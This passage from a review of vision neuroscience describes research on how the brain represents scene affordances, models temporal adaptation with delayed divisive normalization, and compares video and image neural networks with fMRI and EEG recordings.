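The definitions differ greatly. The 2018 function model covered whatever people might do in a place, and its categories fell into groups such as sports and transport. An office and a kitchen differ in function, but people can walk in both. Whether people can walk, swim or climb in a place depends largely on visible surfaces, slopes and open space. Recognizing what people do in an office depends more on knowing how people live. Visual areas might therefore represent possible movements more strongly than functions. This is an inference, and testing it would require comparing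 the broad functions and the six movements in the same brain data.

The task is a less likely reason for the different results. The 2018 study found no clear trace of functions in brain activity while people did a task unrelated to the scenes, but the 2025 study found affordance information during a similar task.

The competing models may matter more. In 2018 the function model by itself correlated weakly but significantly with activity in the parahippocampal area, but this correlation disappeared once the analysis accounted for deep neural network features and objects. In the later project, networks matched the action ratings poorly, so they could account for less of the variance that the ratings explained.

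DNN features were the best model of the scene areas in 2018, but Bartnik and Groen later found much lower correlations between networks and fMRI than earlier studies had. The choice of photographs is a likely reason. The new definition of affordances cannot be, because the comparison does not involve affordances. The 2018 analysis averaged over several pictures from each of 30 deliberately varied categories, while the later one compared 90 individual pictures without prominent objects. Networks may separate a volcano from a kitchen much as the brain does and still be poor at finer distinctions.

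### When affordances appear

fMRI is too slow to show whether the brain works out possible movements at first glance or after some thought. In an EEG follow-up, *Temporal misalignment in scene perception* (2025), Groen's group found that information about locomotive affordances emerged within 200 milliseconds of a scene appearing. It made a unique contribution to the EEG at different times from objects and low-level image features. This is early enough to be part of seeing the scene, although an early signal need not be one that the viewer uses to decide how to move.

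To find where the signal came from, the researchers compared the EEG dissimilarities at each moment with the fMRI dissimilarities from each region. The parahippocampal and occipital areas both contributed, at different times, but the medial area did not. The medial area had matched the action profiles in the first 12 fMRI participants, so its role is the least certain of the three.

Zamboni, Lowndes and colleagues (2026), in *Early spatiotemporal dynamics of navigational affordance coding in the dorsal visual cortex*, found an even earlier signal for a related ability, spotting the routes out of a room. They scanned 14 people with fMRI and with magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity and is as fast as EEG. Information about routes appeared from about 110 milliseconds. The occipital place area carried this information, as Bonner and Epstein had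 found, but it was strongest in earlier visual areas that represent the lower half of the visual field, where the floor usually is.

In a separate experiment, 72 people drew the routes after seeing each room briefly. After 33 milliseconds of viewing, their drawings barely correlated with those of people who had unlimited time (0.06). After 132 milliseconds the correlation was 0.55, and longer viewing hardly raised it.

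Zamboni and colleagues suggest that judging what kind of movement a scene allows is more complex than finding an exit and may rely more on the later scene areas. The difference between 110 and 200 milliseconds fits this, but the studies used different pictures and recording methods, so the gap does not measure how much longer the harder judgement takes. All 50 of Zamboni's scenes were indoors with clear exits, where finding a route may only require finding empty floor.

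### Neural networks and physical experience

Bartnik, Groen and their colleagues gave the same photographs to many neural networks. Networks trained to classify objects or scenes, or to do other visual tasks, matched people's object labels better than their action ratings. In the EEG study, networks fitted the early brain responses well, but mainly because they captured low-level features. For *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational Affordance Perception*, the group also asked people to draw the paths they would take through a scene. The networks represented these paths poorly, depth somewhat better and objects much better.

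Networks came closer to people's judgements after training directly on affordance labels or with the help of language descriptions centred on affordances. In the 2024 conference report, CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, predicted both behaviour and brain activity better than ordinary image classifiers. But none of the models in the 2025 paper fully captured how people perceive the six movements. When the team asked GPT-4 what one could do in the scenes, its answers also differed from people's.

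In the June 2025 announcement, Groen explained the gap by saying that people connect what they see to their experience in a physical world, which AI models cannot do because "they only exist in a computer". She added that machines such as rescue robots and self-driving cars need to understand what they can do in a place as well as what is there. She also said that training AI uses a great deal of energy and is often possible only for large companies, and that understanding how the brain processes information so efficiently could make AI more economical. The study did not measure energy use, so more economical AI remains a hope for future engineering.

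The experiments show a mismatch between people and the models tested, but they do not show that a lack of physical experience caused it. The models differed from people in many other ways, including the pictures they were trained on, the answers they had learned to give and their internal structure. The improvement from affordance labels and language shows that a model can get closer to human judgements without a body. People can presumably also see that a lake is suitable for boating without ever having been in a boat. They may have learned this from books or from watching others, which is closer to how AI models learn.

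Nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 models on Bartnik's photographs, and GPT-4's result is a poor guide to how they would perform. Some AI models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models, now control physical robots. Researchers could test Groen's explanation by training two otherwise identical networks on the same images, giving only one of them experience of the results of its own movements, and checking whether that network matches people's ratings and brain responses more closely.

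## Responses over time and the comparison of brains with video models

When a still photograph appears, activity in visual cortex rises sharply, then falls to a lower level while the photograph remains on the screen. Groen and Winawer studied these changes in New York with ECoG.

Groen, Piantoni and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Dynamics of Neural Responses in Human Visual Cortex*, pooled recordings from epilepsy patients at two medical centres, who watched pictures on a bedside laptop. Reliable responses came from 98 electrodes over early and later visual areas. The researchers varied how long a picture stayed on, the gap between two pictures, and the contrast. When a picture stayed on twice as long, the total response grew but did not double. A second picture shown soon after the first evoked a weaker response, which recovered as the gap grew. Higher contrast made the response earlier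 and, up to a ceiling, larger.

Vision scientists had often studied these effects separately. Groen and colleagues found them all in one experiment and fitted them with a single model.

### A division with a delay

The model is called delayed divisive normalization. Zhou, Benson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting neuronal dynamics with a delayed gain control model*, had already used it to account for fMRI, ECoG and recordings from single cells. It divides the response to what is on the screen now by a measure of recent activity:

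*R*(*t*) = |*L*(*t*)|^*n* / (σ^*n* + |*M*(*t*)|^*n*)

*L* is the drive from the picture. To compute it, the model takes a signal that is 1 while a picture is on and 0 otherwise, and smooths it with a filter that peaks after a time τ₁. *M* is the drive smoothed again with a filter that fades at a rate set by τ₂, so it lags behind *L* and acts as a memory of recent activity. The exponent *n* controls how steeply the response grows with the drive, and σ keeps the denominator above zero. For each electrode, the researchers fit τ₁, τ₂, *n* and σ, as well as an overall delay and scale.

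The lag produces the initial peak. The numerator dominates at first, so the response rises sharply, and then the denominator catches up and lowers it, as Brands, Devore and colleagues (2023) explain in *Differences in temporal adaptation across the human visual hierarchy*.

In a simplified example, time passes in steps, there is no first filter, and *L* is 1 while a picture is on and 0 while it is off. At each step, *M* becomes the average of its previous value and the current *L*. With *n* = 2 and σ = 0.5, the response is *L*²/(0.25 + *M*²).

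| Step with the picture on | Drive *L* | Memory *M* | Response *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The response falls by more than half although the picture stays the same. A picture shown for one step produces a total response of 2.00, and one shown for two steps produces 3.23, so doubling the duration increases the total response by only about 60%.

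If the picture appears for one step, disappears for one step and then appears again, *M* falls only to 0.25 during the gap, so the second response is 1.56, or 78% of the first. After a gap of three steps, it is 1.88, or 94%. The same division also limits how far the response can rise with contrast. Doubling the drive raises the first response from 2 to 3.2, and no drive can raise it to 4.

Groen and colleagues therefore suggest that the brain's adjustments to contrast and to recent input may share a mechanism. The equation's good fit makes this plausible but cannot prove it, because the equation describes the summed activity of many cells, and different circuits could produce the same curve.

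Most tests of the model have also used pictures that lasted less than a second. *Dynamic scaling of temporal normalization in human early visual cortices* reports an fMRI experiment with displays of up to 4.2 seconds. The experiment tested a version of the model in which the memory's time constant changes with the duration of the display, since adaptation happens on more than one timescale. In *A dynamic spatiotemporal normalization model captures perceptual and neural effects*, Chapman and Denison (2025) extended the division to space as well as time, partly to explain how a later stimulus can suppress the response to an earlier one. Both extensions matter for videos, which last for seconds and vary across space.

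### Adaptation to natural images

Earlier ECoG studies of this kind had mostly used simple patterns, which drive early visual areas well but later ones poorly, so a slower response in later areas might have come from unsuitable pictures. Brands, Devore and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal dynamics of short-term neural adaptation across human visual cortex*, used colour images of faces, bodies, buildings, objects and scenes, along with scrambled pictures. They recorded from 79 usable electrodes in four patients. Each trial showed either one picture for 17 to 533 milliseconds or the same picture twice, for 134 milliseconds each time, with a gap of 17 to 533 milliseconds. The response to the first picture can overlap with the response to the second, so the researchers subtracted it before measuring the second response.

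Later areas still responded more slowly, stayed active longer and took longer to recover. After the longest gap, the early areas V1 to V3 had almost fully recovered, but the later areas had not. The model reproduced this with a memory that fades more slowly. If *M* in the example above keeps three quarters of its previous value at each step instead of half, the second response is still 78% of the first after a one-step gap, but 87% instead of 94% after a three-step gap. In their 2023 report on these recordings, Brands and colleagues likewise found the biggest difference between areas at long gaps.

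Electrodes that responded most to one category, such as faces, recovered more slowly after pictures of that category. To capture this, Brands and colleagues let the strength of the model's input vary by category. They also tested two other models with separate channels for brief and lasting responses. Both performed worse in V1 to V3. One did nearly as well in later areas but predicted a burst of activity when a picture shown for a long time disappeared, which the recordings did not show. Brands and colleagues calculated their statistics by resampling electrodes, not patients, so the results give little information about how much people differ.

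Besides being efficient, adaptation may help people recognise objects, as Brands and colleagues proposed in *Improved sensory representations as a result of temporal adaptation*. One of the study's reviewers called the behavioural data compelling but the EEG results "minimal at best". The reviewer also wondered whether the effect would hold for real objects in natural scenes, since the experiment used images of digits.

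Predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and signals the prediction errors, offers a different explanation of adaptation. A repeated picture should be easy to predict and so evoke a smaller response. In *Deep predictive coding networks partly capture neural signatures of short-term temporal adaptation* (2025), Brands and her collaborators tested PredNet, a network that learns to predict the next frame of a video and has units that compute its errors.

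Doubling the duration of a picture less than doubled the response of the error units in PredNet's first layer, as in visual cortex. But PredNet also responded systematically when a picture disappeared. A second picture evoked a slightly weaker response than the first, but unlike in visual cortex, the reduction was no greater when the two pictures were identical. These discrepancies remained with different training data, training methods and types of unit.

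The result is stronger evidence against PredNet than against predictive coding, which other networks could implement differently. Delayed normalization, in its present form, would also fail the comparison of identical and different pictures. Its input specifies when a picture is on and how strongly the picture's category drives the electrode, but not which picture it is, so it would predict the same suppression for two different faces as for one face shown twice. Three of the four patients saw pairs of different pictures, but Brands and colleagues did not analyse those trials in the 2024 study.

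### Ninety-nine networks and ten brains

When the University of Amsterdam announced the 2022 ECoG study, Groen said the next step could be to build these simple computations into computer vision algorithms and see whether the algorithms get better at tasks such as recognising and predicting events in videos. Her group has since compared existing video networks with the brain.

*One Hundred Neural Networks and Brains Watching Videos* (Sartzetaki, Roig and colleagues, 2025) compares 99 networks with fMRI recordings of ten people from the BOLD Moments Dataset, a public collection of brain responses to three-second clips. It uses the 102 clips that each person watched ten times, which gave the least noisy data. About 70% of these clips show children, animals or people doing sports.

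The researchers compared brains and networks using RSA on 5,151 pairs of clips, for each of 17 brain regions and each layer of a network. A network's score for a region was the score of its best layer. They preferred RSA to an encoding model, which reweights a network's features to fit the brain and can hide differences between networks. Because the same clips were used to pick the best layer and to compute its score, all the networks' scores are probably slightly too high.

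Video networks usually differ from image networks in two ways. They combine information across frames, which Sartzetaki and colleagues call temporal modelling, and they learn to name actions instead of objects. To separate the two, the researchers included ten networks that had learned to name actions but processed each frame on its own.

In early visual cortex, networks with temporal modelling matched the brain best. Training on actions without temporal modelling did not improve the match and may have slightly worsened it. In later regions, networks trained on actions generally matched the brain better than those trained on objects, and temporal modelling added little.

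This fits the ECoG finding that early areas respond to faster changes than later ones. But the advantage in later regions appeared only in the networks' final layer, which assigns the action labels. Sartzetaki and colleagues suggest that later regions may mostly represent the kind of action taking place. Alternatively, they suggest, these regions may represent much else about a video that current networks fail to capture, so that the regions and the networks have only the label in common.

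The third factor was architecture. Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image, while transformers can relate any part of their input to any other. The two types had similar best scores, but transformers best matched V2, an early visual area, about a tenth of the way through their layers, compared with about six tenths for convolutional networks.

The fourth factor, training data, had a more specific effect. Four networks matched two face-selective regions less well when trained on Something-Something-v2, whose clips never show faces, than when trained on Kinetics-400, whose clips show human actions. Training on a larger version of Kinetics made hardly any difference.

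Networks that performed more computation tended to match later regions less well. The correlations were strongest in the scene-selective areas, which are the medial (−0.49), occipital (−0.48) and parahippocampal (−0.38) place areas. Sartzetaki and colleagues conclude that efficient networks can more easily achieve human-like representations of meaning. The evidence for this is thin, because the correlation was significant in six of the 17 regions and only the two strongest would remain significant after a strict correction for testing so many regions. The number of parameters was not consistently related to the scores.

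These results all come from one set of recordings. Garcia and colleagues used an encoding model and clips of social actions, and found that video networks had an advantage mainly in later regions that respond to motion and bodies. The importance of temporal modelling in a given region may therefore depend on the clips and the measure.

### Following a video with EEG

At ICLR in 2026, Sartzetaki, Zonneveld and colleagues presented *The Human Brain as a Dynamic Mixture of Expert Models*, which compares more than 100 networks with EEG recorded while people watched short videos. They extended RSA to compare brain activity at each moment with network features from each moment of the video. This produced about ten million scores and showed whether activity at an electrode tracked the video as it changed.

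At first, the EEG best matched networks that recognise objects in still images, in the usual order from simple to complex features. Later, electrodes at the back of the head best matched features of intermediate complexity from networks that recognise actions by combining frames, and activity there closely tracked the video's timing. Electrodes at the front best matched high-level action features from networks that process frames separately, and activity there did not track the video's timing. The frontal signal may reflect a conclusion about what is happening rather than the images themselves. However, electrode positions are only a rough guide to where in the brain the activity arises.

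In machine learning, a "mixture of experts" is a network made of several specialised parts and a mechanism that chooses which parts process each input. Sartzetaki and colleagues use the term as a metaphor for their finding that different kinds of network match the brain best at different times. They did not find separate experts in the brain or a mechanism that chooses between them. A single system whose activity changes as it gathers information could produce the same results. The researchers suggest that one network could match the whole response only if its training were not tied to a single task and its architecture allowed it to switch dynamically.

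Groen's VIDI project is about how the brain understands short videos. The two benchmarks make that question more specific, because a full answer would have to explain how the brain turns fast-changing images into a lasting sense of what someone is doing. Comparing networks with brain recordings can help only if a high score shows something about how the brain works.

### Texture or object recognition

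*Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* cites recent findings that networks that recognise objects more accurately can predict neural responses less well. Many researchers take the success of object-recognition networks in predicting brain activity as a sign that networks and brains recognise objects in similar ways, but if that were so, better recognition should bring better predictions.

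Loke, Soerensen, Groen, Scholte and colleagues tested another explanation in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* (2024). They recorded EEG from 57 people who viewed natural images, synthesised textures and images of objects alone. To synthesise a texture, a program measures local statistics of a picture, such as which edges tend to occur near each other, and generates a new picture with similar statistics. A picture of a dog on a lawn might become a jumble of fur and grass with no recognisable dog.

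If networks match the brain because both recognise objects, the match should weaken when the images are altered to turn objects into texture, but not if it depends on local statistics. Loke and colleagues concluded that texture accounts for the networks' success. Groen, Natalie Cappaert, Scholte and others reached the same conclusion in a 2025 preprint, *Shared texture-like representations underlie deep neural network alignment with human visual processing*. They attribute the networks' alignment with EEG to a shared sensitivity to texture-like local statistics rather than to shared object recognition.

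This is still representational alignment, and it resembles Groen's doctoral finding that a few contrast statistics, which also don't capture where things are, predict early EEG responses. But a high score alone is no longer evidence that a network recognises objects as people do. The segmentation study's title instead attributes the alignment to the processes that divide a scene into parts. The two explanations may be compatible, since a change in texture often marks the edge of an object.

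### Equal scores, different patterns

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested 47 image and video networks on the same recordings as the 2025 video benchmark and found a different problem. For most brain regions, several very different networks scored about as well as the best one, meaning that their average scores fell within the 95% confidence interval of the best network's score.

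To tell such networks apart, Höfling and colleagues looked at how each region relates to the rest of visual cortex. They compared, for instance, one person's V1 with every visual region in another person, which gave V1 a profile of high and low scores. The profiles differed between regions but were very consistent between people. They then computed the same kind of profile for the network layer that best matched V1. If two networks both score 0.3 with V1, but one scores 0.1 with a much later region and the other scores 0.3, an ordinary V1 benchmark would rate them equal, although only the first matches V1 better than the later region.

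No network reproduced the profiles as well as one brain reproduced another's. The V-JEPA 2 networks, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest scores overall but matched the profiles of most regions poorly. Requiring a good profile match as well as a good score left far fewer candidate networks for most regions. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a network can be a useful tool for predicting brain activity without being a model of how the brain produces it.

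This weakens what Sartzetaki and colleagues can say about individual networks. Their best network for V2 came close to the highest score that the noise in the data allows, at least for some of the ten people, but it may still compute something quite different from V2. The same problem weakens their proposal to use the top-scoring networks as starting points for more brain-like ones, and their conclusion about efficiency, which depends on higher scores indicating more human-like representations.

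Their comparisons between groups of networks are more convincing, because they controlled for other differences. Temporal modelling raised scores in early visual cortex among networks with similar training. But Höfling and colleagues found that CLIP, which processes each frame separately, was among the best networks overall, so networks can also score well without temporal modelling. The effect of training without faces rests on four networks, but is also fairly convincing because it appeared in the expected regions.

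The mixture-of-experts interpretation is more open to doubt because it depends on which networks score best at each moment, and the texture experiments showed that a high score with EEG can come from local statistics. But those experiments used still images, and nobody seems to have tested whether similar statistics of moving images would explain the video results.

Groen's 2018 finding that DNN features explain most of what the models captured in scene-selective cortex still holds as a measurement. Those features may, more specifically, represent texture, which is consistent with the good fit of the networks' middle layers. The mismatch between networks and people on possible movements is less affected, because Höfling and colleagues' main concern is that networks pass alignment tests too easily, and the networks did poorly on this one. The ECoG measurements of adaptation do not depend on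 alignment scores.
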